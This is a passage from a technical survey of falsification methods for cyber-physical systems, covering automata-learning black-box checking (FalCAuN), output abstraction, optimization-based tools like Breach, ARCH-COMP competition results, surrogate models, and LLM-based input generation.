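The largest speedup, reported as "up to 66% faster", comes from the fourth requirement, where the mean time fell to about a third. The rules produce only four stronger formulas from this requirement, and Shijubo and colleagues credit the strengthening of "until" with guiding the learner. For the first two requirements, the time fell by 28% and 30%. The tool generated many stronger formulas for these by changing the windows of "always", but violations were hard to find, so the extra model checking made little difference to the total time.

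The time saved on the second requirement is probably more than 30 percent. The reported standard deviations are too small for the means to include the timeouts at 240 minutes each, so the means seem to cover only the successful runs. If every timeout counts as 240 minutes, the mean falls from about 121 minutes to about 73, a saving of 39 percent. The number of successful runs also rose from 37 to 45 out of 50.

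For the third and fifth requirements, the time fell by only about 5 percent. Shijubo and colleagues attribute the small gain on the third to the formulas derived from it, most of which are also hard to violate because a run must combine high revolutions with a gear below fourth at almost the same moment. They say the fifth is so easy to violate that the additional model checking takes up much of the time saved. But these two results are weak evidence of any gain. The times for the third requirement have standard deviations of 19 and 26 minutes, so a difference of one minute between means of 50 runs could easily be chance, as could the difference of 0.3 minutes for the fifth.

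The experiments averaged less than 0.2 seconds per simulation, including learning and model checking. With a simulator that takes several seconds per run, model checking would add little to the total time, so the saving in time would be close to the saving in simulations. The saving in simulations was 59 percent for the fourth requirement and between 4 and 30 percent for the others.

Model checking may still require too much computation for requirements with many temporal operators, because the number of stronger formulas grows quickly. Shijubo and colleagues propose a binary search over the formulas so that the tool checks fewer of them. They also suggest rewriting several operators at once.

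### Merging outputs that do not affect the verdict

The requirement can also reduce the size of the automaton. *Efficient Black-Box Checking with Specification-Guided Abstraction* (Matsumoto, Watanabe et al., 2025) merges outputs whose difference doesn't affect whether the system satisfies φ. Each output is the set of propositions that are true at that step. If φ is ◇r, for instance, the learner only has to distinguish outputs that contain r from those that don't.

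Waga's output mapper already uses the coarsest ranges that decide each inequality in the requirement. The new method goes further because it preserves the verdict only for the requirement as a whole. Take the requirement "eventually p or eventually q":

φ = ◇p ∨ ◇q.

The four possible outputs are {}, {p}, {q} and {p, q}. A run satisfies φ once it contains any output other than {}. Exchanging {p} for {q} or {p, q} therefore never changes the verdict, so the four outputs reduce to two classes.

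In the original toy system, let p mean that the speed is between 50 and 79, and q that it is at least 80. The table shows the outputs on input a. Input b always resets the speed and produces {}.

| Current speed | Output after input a | Class of that output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | {} | neither |
| 30 | {p} | at least one |
| 60 | {q} | at least one |
| 90 | {q} | at least one |

With the full outputs, the Mealy machine needs three states, one for speed 0, one for speed 30, and one for speeds 60 and 90. With the classes, speeds 30, 60 and 90 behave the same way, so two states are enough. Both machines violate φ when the input b is repeated forever.

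The learner can build the smaller machine directly, without building the larger one first. L* treats two prefixes as one state only if their outputs are identical, but Matsumoto and colleagues require only that the outputs be equivalent. The rest of the learning works much as before. Because the smaller machine has fewer states, learning it takes fewer membership queries.

### Why the verdict stays the same

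Matsumoto and colleagues prove that the original machine satisfies the requirement φ if and only if the abstracted one does. Two outputs are equivalent if replacing one with the other at a single step never changes whether a sequence satisfies φ. An abstracted run may make such replacements at infinitely many steps, so it is not obvious that it satisfies φ exactly when the original run does.

If φ is a safety property, a sequence violates φ exactly when its abstracted version does. Every violation has a finite prefix that no continuation can repair. The tester can replace the outputs in this prefix with their abstracted versions one at a time, and after each replacement every continuation still violates φ. The abstracted sequence therefore violates φ too. The replacements also work in the other direction, so if the abstracted sequence violates φ, the original does as well.

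The same argument applies to co-safety properties, whose satisfaction can always be confirmed from a finite run. The example ◇p ∨ ◇q is a co-safety property because a single occurrence of p or q satisfies it.

The argument fails for a requirement such as □◇p (p occurs infinitely often). Changing one output never affects whether a run satisfies it, so all outputs would count as equivalent, even though changing all of them can turn a run with infinitely many p's into one with none. Engineering requirements with deadlines do not have this problem.

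### When merging slows the search

Matsumoto and colleagues tested the method on a simulation model of an automatic transmission with several sets of requirements. One set limits engine revolutions in first gear to 4,400, 4,450, 4,500 or 4,550. Another concerns speeds below 20 in third gear. The last contains a single formula, in which g is the gear and ω the engine revolutions:

□((v < 105 ∧ g < 3) ∨ ω < 4650).

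Abstraction made the checking faster in some cases and slower in others. Partial abstraction, which merges fewer outputs, improved the times.

Merging outputs that do not affect the verdict can slow the search even when it makes the machine smaller, because those outputs can still show progress towards a violation. In the slow toy system with the requirement □¬over, the outputs "ok" and "fast" are equivalent. Merging them removes the intermediate goal "fast", so random testing again needs about a million runs instead of a few thousand. Merging also saves no states here, because the exact machine has 20 states with or without "fast".

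The full abstraction is especially likely to discard useful information when a requirement contains "or". To violate p ∨ q, a run has to make both p and q false. For □(p ∨ q), the full abstraction merges {p}, {q} and {p, q}, so the learner cannot distinguish a run that has made one of them false from a run that has made neither false. Matsumoto and colleagues therefore propose a disjunct-sensitive abstraction, which also preserves whether each operand of an "or" holds and so keeps these three outputs separate.

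The three inequalities in the last transmission requirement can be true or false in eight combinations. The full abstraction has only two classes, according to whether the part inside "always" holds. The disjunct-sensitive version has four, because it records separately whether v < 105 ∧ g < 3 holds and whether ω < 4650 holds. It still merges the different ways the first condition can fail, such as high speed in a low gear and low speed in a high gear.

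Merging should therefore speed up the checking if the extra outputs only create states irrelevant to the violation, but slow it down if they mark steps toward it. An equivalence test guided by robustness can offset part of this slowdown, because it computes robustness from the real-valued signals rather than the merged outputs. This works less well for "or", because its robustness has plateaus.

In related settings too, a smaller model can take longer to analyze. *Specification-Guided Path Shortcutting for Efficient Probabilistic Model Checking* (2026) extends the idea from single outputs to whole paths, for known Markov chains (models whose transitions are random). In the largest benchmark, this reduced the model from 18.8 million to 7.9 million states and the total time from 1,065 to 494 seconds. In a small one, removing 17 states increased the number of transitions from 5,268 to 132,103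 and made the analysis about ten times slower. A Mealy machine cannot grow this way because it has exactly one transition for each state and input. The risk there comes from the search for distinguishing inputs, which a known model does not require.

Abstraction also limits which strengthened requirements can be checked. A machine with the full abstraction for □(p ∨ q) cannot be checked against □(p ∧ q), because {p} and {p, q} look the same in it. The disjunct-sensitive version keeps them separate, so it should be the better choice for a tester who wants to combine abstraction with strengthened requirements.

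## Comparison with optimization-based falsification tools

Most falsification tools compute the robustness of each run and use a numerical optimizer to search for an input that makes it negative, without learning an automaton. Waga, who compared FalCAuN with Breach in 2020, describes the MATLAB toolboxes Breach and S-TaLiRo as the mature tools of this kind. The falsification category of ARCH-COMP provides a second comparison, which includes more tools and reports the number of simulations instead of the time in minutes.

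### How the optimizer searches

An optimizer adjusts a fixed list of numbers, whereas an input signal has a value at every instant. The tool therefore sets the signal only at a few instants, called control points, and interpolates between them, for example by holding each value until the next control point. With p control points and n input signals, the optimizer has p · n numbers to choose. The tool then repeats four steps:

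1. Build an input signal from the current numbers.
2. Simulate the system on it.
3. Compute the robustness of the output. If it is negative, report the input as a witness and stop.
4. Pass the robustness to the optimizer, which proposes new numbers.

Suppose again that the toy system accepts any increase in speed from 0 to 30 per step, and the tester uses three control points. Three increases of 20 give speeds of 20, 40 and 60, so the requirement □(v < 80) has robustness 20. Raising any one increase by 5 lowers the robustness to 15. The optimizer can follow this slope until it reaches, say, three increases of 27, which bring the speed to 81 and violate the requirement.

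Optimizers differ in how they propose new candidates. CMA-ES, which Waga used in Breach, draws a group of candidates from a normal distribution, then shifts and reshapes the distribution towards those with the lowest robustness. Simulated annealing changes a single candidate at random. It keeps every improvement and sometimes accepts a worse candidate, which lets it escape local optima. It accepts worse candidates less often as the search goes on.

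*Towards Efficient Input Space Exploration for Falsification*, by Prabhu and Savaliya, describes a trade-off in choosing p. A signal with few control points changes slowly and may miss a violation, but many control points give the optimizer too many numbers to search. The paper suggests varying the input only during an interval as long as the system takes to settle after a sudden change. For an 80-second simulation with a control point every two seconds and a settling time of 20 seconds, this reduces the number of control points from 41 to 22. In the 2021 competition, S-TaLiRo used seven control points for the transmission's throttle and three for its brake on most requirements, so it searched over ten numbers. In Waga's experiment, Breach had 30 control points for each of two inputs, so it searched over 60.

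### Flat robustness and mixed scales

The search depends on robustness changing when the input changes. Ernst and Fejlek (2024), in *Exploring Behaviors of Hybrid Systems via the Voronoi Bias over Output Signals*, give a requirement on the transmission for which it usually does not. With v for speed and g for gear, it is

¬(◇[0,10](v > 50) ∧ ◇[10,20](g < 2) ∧ ◇[20,30](g > 3)).

A violation needs a speed above 50 in the first ten seconds, first gear at some point in the next ten, and fourth gear in the last ten. Suppose a run reaches speed 60 early on, drops no lower than third gear in the middle and is in fourth gear at the end. The three conditions then have robustness 10, −1 and 1. Their conjunction takes the smallest value, −1, and the requirement negates it, so its robustness is 1. If the driver brakes slightly harder in the middle but the car stays in third gear, the robustness is still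 1. Ernst and Fejlek report that CMA-ES almost always stops immediately on such a requirement, because neighbouring inputs all have the same robustness.

A second failure occurs when a formula combines signals of different sizes. Another of their requirements, with ω for engine revolutions, is

(□[0,29](v < 100) ∨ □[29,30](v > 64)) ∧ □[0,29](ω < 4770 ∨ □[0,1](ω > 1000)).

An input that violates either half of the formula violates the whole formula. Suppose that on some run the speed half has robustness 20 and the revolutions half has robustness 1,500. The whole formula then has the smaller value, 20. If a change to the throttle lowers the revolutions half's robustness from 1,500 to 500, the formula's robustness stays at 20, so the optimizer gets no signal of the progress. Its search is guided by the speed half instead, even if the revolutions half would be easier to violate.

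Ernst and Fejlek measured this effect by starting CMA-ES from 50 random inputs. With 2,500 simulations, 12 runs violated the revolutions requirement when it was the only one. After they added the speed requirement, none did, although any input that violates the revolutions requirement also violates the combined formula.

ForeSee, a tool built on Breach, avoids comparing values on different scales. It uses a tree search to pick one part of the formula at a time, minimizes the robustness of that part, and evaluates the other parts only as true or false. Ernst and Fejlek ignore robustness altogether and choose inputs that lead to outputs unlike those seen so far. In black-box checking, both failures affect only the guided equivalence test, because the model checker works only with true and false.

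### The 2020 experiment

Waga compared the tools on the seven groups of requirements introduced earlier, using the automatic transmission model with its conventional controller. The four-gear model comes from a MathWorks example and is a standard benchmark in this field. The requirements in each group share a template but have different constants, such as speed limits ranging from 100 to 120.

FalCAuN and Breach each ran ten times. FalCAuN had a limit of four hours for a whole group of requirements, while Breach had 15 minutes for each requirement. In the table, p, q, r and s stand for the constants, and "black-box checking" means the version with the genetic algorithm. The times are averages over only the violations that each tool found.

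| Template | Requirements | Violations, black-box checking | Violations, Breach | Minutes, black-box checking | Minutes, Breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| □(v < p) | 9 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 69 | 12 |
| □(g = 3 → v > p) | 5 | 4.9 | 2.0 | 74 | 0.2 |
| ◇[p,q](v < r ∨ v > s) | 8 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 13 | 22 |
| □[0,26](v < p) ∨ □[28,28](v > q) | 9 | 6.9 | 2.6 | 163 | 22 |
| □(ω < p ∨ X(ω > q)) | 6 | 6.0 | 3.0 | 134 | 5.8 |
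| □(v < p → □[0,q](v < r)) | 12 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 3.5 | 10 |
| a new gear p stays engaged for q time units | 12 | 12.0 | 9.0 | 1.8 | 0.4 |

Black-box checking found more violations than Breach in four groups and the same number in the other three. Breach was much faster on the speed limits. In the groups where Breach found fewer violations, its short times are a poor measure of its speed because they exclude failed searches.

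The time limits favoured black-box checking in those four groups. Breach had 75 minutes in total for the five requirements on third gear, 135 for the nine that need high speed and then braking, and 90 for the six on engine revolutions. FalCAuN had 240 minutes each time, and its average times for the last two of these groups exceeded Breach's total limit. But more time might not have helped Breach much. Waga observes that CMA-ES stops when the slope of the robustness is too small, and he gives the third-gear requirements as an example.

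Waga varied the sixth group from 2 requirements to 36, and the full figures show how the computation required grows with the size of the group. Breach found as many violations as FalCAuN at every size, including 31 of the 36 in the largest group.

| Requirements | Violations, random sampling | Minutes, black-box checking | Minutes, Breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 3.2 | 4.4 |
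| 8 | 6.1 | 4.1 | 7.7 |
| 12 | 9.0 | 3.5 | 10.0 |
| 18 | 12.0 | 3.2 | 12.5 |
| 36 | 30.0 | 8.0 | 36.3 |

These requirements are easy to falsify, since random sampling also finds most of the violations, and a single run can violate all 18 in the fifth row. A tester could check every Breach run against all the requirements not yet falsified without running more simulations, and this alone might remove most of Breach's disadvantage. The experiment therefore shows that sharing runs between requirements helps, but not that sharing them requires an automaton.

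The occasional failures of the random equivalence test also show in its average times, which were 142 minutes for 8 requirements and 288 for 12, but only 2.4 for 18. Waga attributes the long times to outliers. Since the 288-minute average exceeds the four-hour limit, at least one trial must have run past it.

### How much comes from inputs, learning and robustness

FalCAuN and Breach differ in several ways. FalCAuN chose among four extreme input combinations, while Breach could use any real values, and only FalCAuN learned and model-checked an automaton. Both tools used robustness, but Waga varied only this element separately, by replacing FalCAuN's guided equivalence test with a random one.

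Robustness explains very little of the advantage. Consider the second, fourth and fifth groups in the first table, which contain 20 requirements:

| Method | Violations found, of 20 |
|---|---|
| Random sampling | 3.0 |
| Breach | 7.6 |
| Black-box checking, random test | 17.0 |
| Black-box checking, genetic algorithm | 17.8 |

The genetic algorithm finds 10.2 more violations than Breach. With a random equivalence test, which does not optimize anything, the advantage is still 9.4. This casts doubt on part of Waga's explanation. He attributes the advantage to the search over discrete inputs, which works better than CMA-ES when different parts of the input affect the robustness differently.

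The remaining 9.4 come from the learned automaton and the restricted inputs together. If random sampling used the same four combinations, as seems likely, the automaton and model checking raised the count from 3 to 17. Choosing extreme inputs at random is not enough for these requirements, but a good optimizer restricted to the same inputs might be. There are 4³⁰ sequences of 30 symbols, about 10¹⁸, a far smaller space than 60 real numbers. Waga did not run Breach on the four combinations, or the genetic algorithm without an automaton, so we can't tell how much of the 9.4 comes from the automaton and how much from the restricted inputs.

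Results from the 2021 competition suggest that the description of the input can matter a great deal. The competition has two input formats. In the free format each team chooses the shape of its signals, while the fixed format prescribes it and lets the transmission's inputs jump at most once every five time units. That year Breach first tried up to 64 inputs with only extreme values at the control points, then some spread evenly over the input space, and finally optimized from the best of them with the Nelder-Mead method. Ernst and colleagues report these results for 50 trials of at most 300 simulations:

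| Requirement | Breach, free format | Breach, fixed format |
|---|---|---|
| Speed stays below 120 for 20 seconds | 50 trials succeed, 11 simulations | no trial succeeds |
| A shift into first gear lasts 2.5 seconds | 41 succeed, 75 simulations | 50 succeed, 7 simulations |
| A shift into fourth gear lasts 2.5 seconds | 21 succeed, 85 simulations | 50 succeed, 3 simulations |

Both columns use the same optimization method, yet success rates range from 0% to 100%. The last two rows resemble Waga's gear requirements, for which Breach found 9 of 12 violations in 2020. With the fixed format, Breach found violations of the competition's version for each of the four gears in every trial, using between 3 and 7 simulations. Breach may therefore have missed the other three violations in Waga's group mostly because of its settings.

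Waga's report that random sampling found no violations of the gear requirements is also hard to explain, because random inputs in the later competitions violated the related requirement for second gear after four simulations on average. The comparison of 20 requirements above therefore leaves out the gear group.

FalStar, another tool from 2021, does well with simple inputs. It samples extreme values first and refines them gradually, without an automaton or an elaborate optimizer. It found a violation of the 120 speed limit in all 50 trials, with an average of 33 simulations, compared with 119 for S-TaLiRo, which optimizes over real values. FalStar's team knew in advance that two to four control points were enough for the transmission, so this result makes the tool look somewhat better than it is.

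### Rules of the falsification competition

Khandait and colleagues report the 2026 edition, in which each tool attempts every requirement ten times, with at most 1,500 simulations per attempt. They measure efficiency by the mean and median number of simulations over the successful attempts. A tool that usually fails can therefore have a low mean, so the mean has to be read alongside the success rate.

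The teams run the tools on their own computers and submit the violating inputs. An independent checker then tests whether each input stays within the permitted range, whether it violates the requirement, and whether the reported robustness is consistent with that result. In the free format, teams may choose their control points, but the choice must be "reasonable" and must not exploit prior knowledge of the solution. The rules leave this judgement to common sense.

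Eight tools took part in the 2026 competition. Breach and S-TaLiRo no longer compete under their own names, but four of the eight derive from them. ForeSee extends Breach, ARIsTEO and ATheNA extend S-TaLiRo, and Ψ-TaLiRo is the Python version of S-TaLiRo. The other four are FalCAuN; FlexiFal, which learns a decision tree; CRLFal, which uses reinforcement learning; and GLLMPro, which uses a large language model to propose inputs.

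### FalCAuN in the competition

FalCAuN first entered the competition in 2021, when the limit was 300 simulations. Ernst and colleagues give two success rates for it, one counting every simulation towards the limit and the other counting only those used for equivalence tests. For the 120 speed limit in the free format, FalCAuN succeeded in none of 50 trials by the first count and in 48 by the second. For a limit on engine revolutions, it succeeded in 5 by the first count and 29 by the second. Building the automaton had used up many of the allowed simulations before the search could find a violation.

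It did better with the fixed format, where it found a speed-limit violation in 46 of 50 trials, using an average of 171 simulations. Breach and ARIsTEO found none. S-TaLiRo succeeded in all 50 trials with about the same number of simulations, and FalStar needed 33.

A budget of 1,500 simulations is enough for FalCAuN to do both learning and testing. The next table gives the mean number of simulations in the free format in 2026, with the number of successful attempts in brackets if below ten. "Uniform random" is a baseline that draws inputs without guidance. The last row is for five cars in a line, where the tester drives the first car.

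| Requirement | Uniform random | ForeSee | Ψ-TaLiRo | FalCAuN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed below 120 for 20 seconds | none | 473 (8) | none | 448 |
| Revolutions below 4,750 for 10 seconds | 8 | 52 (7) | 10 | 128 |
| With low revolutions, speed below 35 for 4 seconds | 74 | 108 | 187 | 501 |
| With low revolutions, speed below 50 for 8 seconds | 251 | 252 | 545 (9) | none |
| With low revolutions, speed below 65 for 20 seconds | 185 | 149 | 249 | 449 |
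| The three previous requirements together | 59 | 163 | 66 | 616 |
| Gap between the last two cars at most 40 | 10 | 39 | 23 | 198 |

"With low revolutions" means that the speed limit applies only if the revolutions stay below 3,000 for 30 seconds. Ψ-TaLiRo's figures come from a harder setting, because it shared 1,500 simulations among all ten transmission requirements.

Random inputs need fewer simulations than FalCAuN in six of the seven rows. In the remaining row, the speed limit, random inputs never produced a violation, while FalCAuN found one in all ten attempts and ForeSee in eight, with a similar number of simulations. Much of FalCAuN's success here is probably due to its restricted inputs. A car reaches its highest speed with full throttle and no brake, and FalCAuN's only throttle values were 0, 50 and 100. ATheNA combines robustness with a hand-written score, which here rewarded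 high throttle and low brake, but it found no violation in any of its ten attempts. It is evidently difficult to keep the throttle close enough to its maximum for long enough when searching over real values.

The same restriction may explain why FalCAuN fails in the fourth row. ATheNA's score for the requirements with low revolutions steers the average throttle towards 45 percent, and FalCAuN can only approximate this by switching between its three throttle values. This explanation is a guess, because FalCAuN did find a violation for the neighbouring limits of 35 and 65.

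Each of FalCAuN's figures may come from a single run, which would make them weaker evidence than ten attempts would suggest. In every row where it succeeded, the mean equals the median, as it would if all ten attempts had used the same number of simulations. The figures also match those in *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) from a year earlier.

The 2025 results include more requirements on the five cars. For one requirement, FalCAuN needed 38 simulations and random inputs needed 15. For another, FalCAuN needed 61, random inputs needed 78, and ForeSee needed 21. Random inputs never violated a third requirement. FalCAuN reported violations of it in five of ten attempts, but the checker did not confirm FalCAuN's results.

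Such failures result from how signals are sampled. In 2021 the checker confirmed 12 of 46 reported violations for the limit of 35 and none of 77 for the limit of 65. The unconfirmed inputs had an average robustness of about 18 across these requirements. One plausible cause is that the revolutions rose slightly above 3,000 between two samples, so the speed limit no longer applied. FalCAuN can now record the highest and lowest values between control points, which prevents the error unless the formula nests temporal operators.

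FalCAuN still cannot handle some parts of the competition. The requirements on gear changes refer to a tenth of a second, and sampling that often would make the formulas too large for the model checker. FalCAuN also has no results for the fixed format in 2025 and 2026 because it currently produces only signals that change linearly between control points.

The leading tools on the transmission need far fewer simulations than any in the table. In 2025, FReaK, which learns an approximate model of the dynamics and searches that model, violated all ten requirements in every attempt, with averages between 1 and 9 simulations. FReaK was not entered in 2026. That year, CRLFal needed 31 simulations on average to violate the speed limit, compared with 448 for FalCAuN. The comparison is only approximate because CRLFal's figure comes from the fixed format.

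### When each approach needs fewer simulations

For a single requirement that ordinary inputs can violate, optimization and even random sampling have needed fewer simulations than black-box checking. FalCAuN must run simulations to learn its first automaton before it can use that automaton to look for violations, while on these benchmarks a few dozen to a few hundred runs are often enough to find a violation without an automaton. Optimization also has the advantage when a violation depends on input values that the input mapper does not include.

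Black-box checking has matched or beaten several optimizers when the violation lies at the edge of the input range, as with the 120 speed limit. A tester who suspects such a violation should try extreme inputs first. Breach did this in the free format in 2021 and needed far fewer simulations than FalCAuN.

The evidence for black-box checking is strongest for requirements that need a particular order of events, such as high speed followed by hard braking, and for groups of related requirements. In Waga's series, Breach was slightly faster than black-box checking for two requirements and slower for four or more. These results are running times, but where black-box checking was faster, it probably also needed fewer simulations, because both tools simulated the same model and only black-box checking spends extra time on learning. The competition has not tested this advantage on groups of requirements.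 It counts the effort for each requirement separately, so its results don't reflect the benefit of using one automaton for several. No one has compared black-box checking with an optimizer that shares its runs between requirements and uses the same four inputs.

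## Falsifiers that learn other kinds of model

Falsifiers can learn models other than automata from their simulations. *Finding Safety Violations of AI-Enabled Control Systems* (2024), which replaces a neural controller with a short program, lists FalCAuN's Mealy machine among surrogate models. A surrogate is a fast learned model that a tool searches in place of a slow simulator.

Most other surrogates predict numbers instead of symbols. Some predict the robustness of a whole run from its input, while others predict how the system's state changes from moment to moment. Whichever model a tool uses, it confirms a candidate input as black-box checking does, by simulating the real system on that input and reporting a violation only if the real run violates the requirement.

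### Models of the robustness

A Gaussian process is a statistical model that predicts a normal distribution for each input instead of a single value. The distribution is narrow near inputs that the tool has already tried and wide far from them. Silvetti, Policriti and Bortolussi (2017), in *An Active Learning Approach to the Falsification of Black Box Cyber-Physical Systems*, fit such a model to the robustness of past runs. If the model predicts mean μ and standard deviation σ for some input, the estimated probability that this input violates the requirement is

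P(robustness < 0) = Φ(−μ/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The tool spreads candidate inputs evenly over the input space, draws one with a chance proportional to this probability, simulates it and refits the model.

Suppose one input has predicted robustness 15 with standard deviation 10, and another has 30 with standard deviation 30. Their probabilities of a violation are Φ(−1.5), about 7 percent, and Φ(−1), about 16 percent. The tool is more likely to try the second input, although its predicted robustness is higher, because the prediction is less certain. Bayesian optimization generally balances low predictions against uncertain ones in this way.

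Silvetti and colleagues also let the search choose the times of the control points. The search starts with constant signals and gradually adds control points. In one example, a violation needs an input that switches from low to high between times 0.51 and 0.55. A signal with evenly spaced control points needs at least nine of them to do this, but a single switch is enough if its time can vary.

For a requirement with several parts, the tool fits a separate Gaussian process to each part and combines the probabilities, so signals on different scales cannot mask each other. On an artificial function with two parts, this reduced the average number of evaluations from 55 to 17.

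Their main test used the automatic transmission with its conventional controller, with 50 runs per requirement. One requirement was that if engine revolutions stay at or below 4,000 for 30 seconds, the speed stays at or below 75 for the first ten. The method needed 8.5 simulations on average, compared with 43.1 for the best of three search methods in S-TaLiRo. The lowest average for any requirement was 3.2. But fitting the models takes time, so the method saves time overall only if simulations are slow. On the requirement that needed 8.5 simulations, the whole search took 9.1 seconds, compared with 4.9 for S-TaLiRo.

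*Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Kundu, Gon and Ray, 2025) introduces DTFal, which predicts robustness with a decision tree and is one of two methods in the tool FlexiFal. DTFal simulates random inputs and builds a tree whose branches compare single input values with thresholds. Each leaf predicts the mean robustness of the runs that fall into it. DTFal picks the leaves with negative predictions or, if there are none, the leaf whose prediction is closest to zero. The conditions on the path to a leaf describe a region of inputs, and DTFal simulates random samples from that region. If it finds no violation, it adds the new runs to the data and rebuilds the tree.

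DTFal found violations for 33 of 37 requirements. For the aircraft that must avoid the ground, it found a violation in all ten trials, using 372 simulations on average. The tree is especially useful when a tester wants many violations, because a good region contains many of them. For the aircraft, finding one violation took 400 simulations and finding fifty took 500.

Reinforcement-learning falsifiers choose the input step by step while the simulation runs. They train a policy to select the next input based on the outputs so far, and reward it for low robustness. Akazaki, Liu and colleagues proposed this approach in *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) to reduce the number of simulations, but their evaluation was only preliminary. CRLFal is a more recent tool of this kind. Its average of 31 simulations for the speed limit of 120 came from the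 competition's fixed format.

Each of the three kinds of model is specific to one requirement, because a different requirement assigns different robustness values to the same runs. A tool that has stored the output signals can recompute their robustness for a new requirement without simulating again, and building a decision tree took Kundu and colleagues less than 16 seconds for every requirement. But the stored runs cluster around inputs that looked promising for the old requirement, and those inputs may not be relevant to the new one.

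### Models of the dynamics

A model of the dynamics predicts the system's next state from its current state and input. The tool uses the requirement only when it searches the model, so the same model can be used for several requirements, as a learned automaton can.

FReaK, introduced by Bak, Bogomolov and colleagues (2024) in *Falsification using Reachability of Surrogate Koopman Models*, uses a linear model. Most control loops are not linear, but extra variables can make a nonlinear system look linear. Take a system with two variables that change at each step as follows:

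x → 0.5x and y → y + x².

The square makes the second rule nonlinear. If we add a third variable w = x², the rules become x → 0.5x, y → y + w and w → 0.25w, which are all linear. Koopman models use this idea. *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* (Kötz, Sjöberg and Åkesson, 2026) points out that for most nonlinear systems no finite list of extra variables works exactly. The linear model is therefore usually an approximation.

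FReaK first fits its model to one random simulation. It computes the set of states that the model can reach, then solves an optimization problem to find the trajectory in this set with the lowest robustness. Some variables in the problem are binary, since a formula can involve choices, such as which side of an "or" to satisfy. If the real system satisfies the requirement when run on the resulting input, FReaK adds the run to its data and refits the model. The optimization is the bottleneck. Its solving time can grow exponentially with the number of binary variables, according to *Fast Koopman Surrogate Falsification Using Linear Relaxations and Weights* (Bak, Hekal and colleagues, 2025).

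NNFal, the other method in FlexiFal, trains a neural network on random simulations to predict the state at any time from the starting state and the input signal. For the transmission, the training data had 10 million rows and training took four hours. The tool can then use software made for testing neural networks. Adversarial attacks follow the network's gradients towards an input with an unsafe output, while network verifiers try to cover all inputs.

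Searching the network can be very fast. For a requirement on five cars in a line, an attack found a violation in 0.11 seconds, and confirming it on the real model took 23.5 seconds. But if a candidate is spurious, NNFal only removes that input from the search and does not correct the network, so the next candidate may be almost the same. For the speed limit of 120, NNFal succeeded in one of ten trials. It found violations for 14 of the 37 requirements, partly because it can only handle requirements that define a set of unsafe states. Kundu and colleagues reuse each network for all such requirements on the same system and do not count its training time in the search time.

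FalConN, the tool by Kötz and colleagues, needs far less data. It learns a neural ODE, which is a differential equation whose right-hand side is a neural network, here with two hidden layers of 16 and 8 neurons. The tool works as follows:

1. Simulate the system once on an input that jumps at random between its lowest and highest permitted values.
2. Train the network until the solution of the differential equation matches the recorded runs.
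3. Use symbolic regression, a search over short formulas, to find one that reproduces the network's output. This gives the optimizer exact derivatives.
4. Choose the input at every time step so that the formula predicts the lowest possible robustness.
5. Simulate the real system on this input. If it satisfies the requirement, add the run to the data and return to step 2.

The optimizer in step 4 needs smooth functions, but robustness contains maxima and minima. FalConN therefore replaces the maximum of m numbers a₁, …, aₘ with

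(1/k) ln(e^(ka₁) + … + e^(kaₘ)),

which exceeds the true maximum by at most ln(m)/k. With the tool's setting k = 2 and 100 numbers, the error can reach 2.3. The test system is the competition's magnet with a neural controller. Its reference position ranges only from 1 to 3, so this error can be larger than the whole range. The approximation can still point the search in the right direction, but only the exact robustness of the real run can confirm a violation.

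Two of the magnet's requirements are that the position must settle near the reference within two seconds of deviating from it, with tolerances of about 3 and 4 percent. The third describes the first three seconds in detail and allows the reference to vary only between 1.95 and 2.05. The table gives the mean number of simulations, followed in brackets by the number of successful attempts if it is below ten. FReaK's figures are from the 2024 competition.

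| Requirement | FalConN | FReaK, free format | FReaK, fixed format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settles within about 3 percent | 3.0 | 2.0 | 37.2 |
| Settles within about 4 percent | 2.4 | 30.9 | 534.0 |
| First three seconds | 4.8 (6) | 192.3 | 165.3 |

FalConN was limited to ten simulations per attempt, and Kötz and colleagues did not count violations found when the optimizer had failed to converge, so the comparison is strict in these respects. But FalConN could change the reference at every time step of 0.1 or 0.2 seconds, and it violated the first two requirements by changing the reference so often that the position never settled. FReaK's averages for these requirements differ by a factor of 17 or more between the two input formats, so much of FalConN's advantage may come from its freer inputs.

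FalConN cannot yet handle systems that switch between modes, such as a transmission with gears. Kötz and colleagues tested it only on the magnet.

### Language models as falsifiers

A large language model can generate test inputs without any training on the system. One such tool, GLLMPro, took part in the 2026 competition. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) describes another, LLM-Falsifier. Its prompt contains the requirement, the names and ranges of the inputs, and the ten most recent runs. For each run, the prompt gives the input, the robustness, some output values and the critical time, which is the moment that determines the robustness (for a speed limit, the moment of highest speed). The language model generates one new input, the simulator runs it, and the process repeats until a run violates the requirement.

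The main experiments used GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, with at most 100 simulations per attempt and ten attempts per requirement. For each of 21 requirements, Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues compared the results with those of the best tool in the 2025 competition, which was FReaK in 20 cases. LLM-Falsifier did better on 12 requirements and tied on two. On six of the 21, its first input caused a violation in every attempt.

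The names of the signals explain some of this success. Before its first simulation, a separate open-weight model reasoned that full throttle and no brake would exceed the speed limit of 120. With the even smaller GPT-5 nano, Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues measured how much the information in the prompt helps:

| Information in the prompt | Speed below 120 for 20 seconds | With low revolutions, speed below 50 for 8 seconds |
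|---|---|---|
| Numbered inputs and robustness only | 25.2 (9) | 60.2 (5) |
| Also signal names and the requirement | 1.4 | 50.7 (9) |
| Also output values | 1.4 | 14.2 |
| Also the critical time | 1.2 | 9.3 |

The figures are again the mean number of simulations, with the number of successful attempts in brackets. The second requirement calls for high speed at low revolutions, and the names helped less with it than the outputs of earlier runs did.

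The result for the requirement on the magnet's first three seconds needs another explanation. GPT-5 nano violated this requirement with its first input in all ten attempts, even when the prompt contained neither the names nor the requirement. FReaK needed 192 simulations, and uniform random inputs never succeeded. The language model's default guess, perhaps a constant signal or one at the limits of its range, probably violated the requirement by luck. A tester could try a few such signals without a language model.

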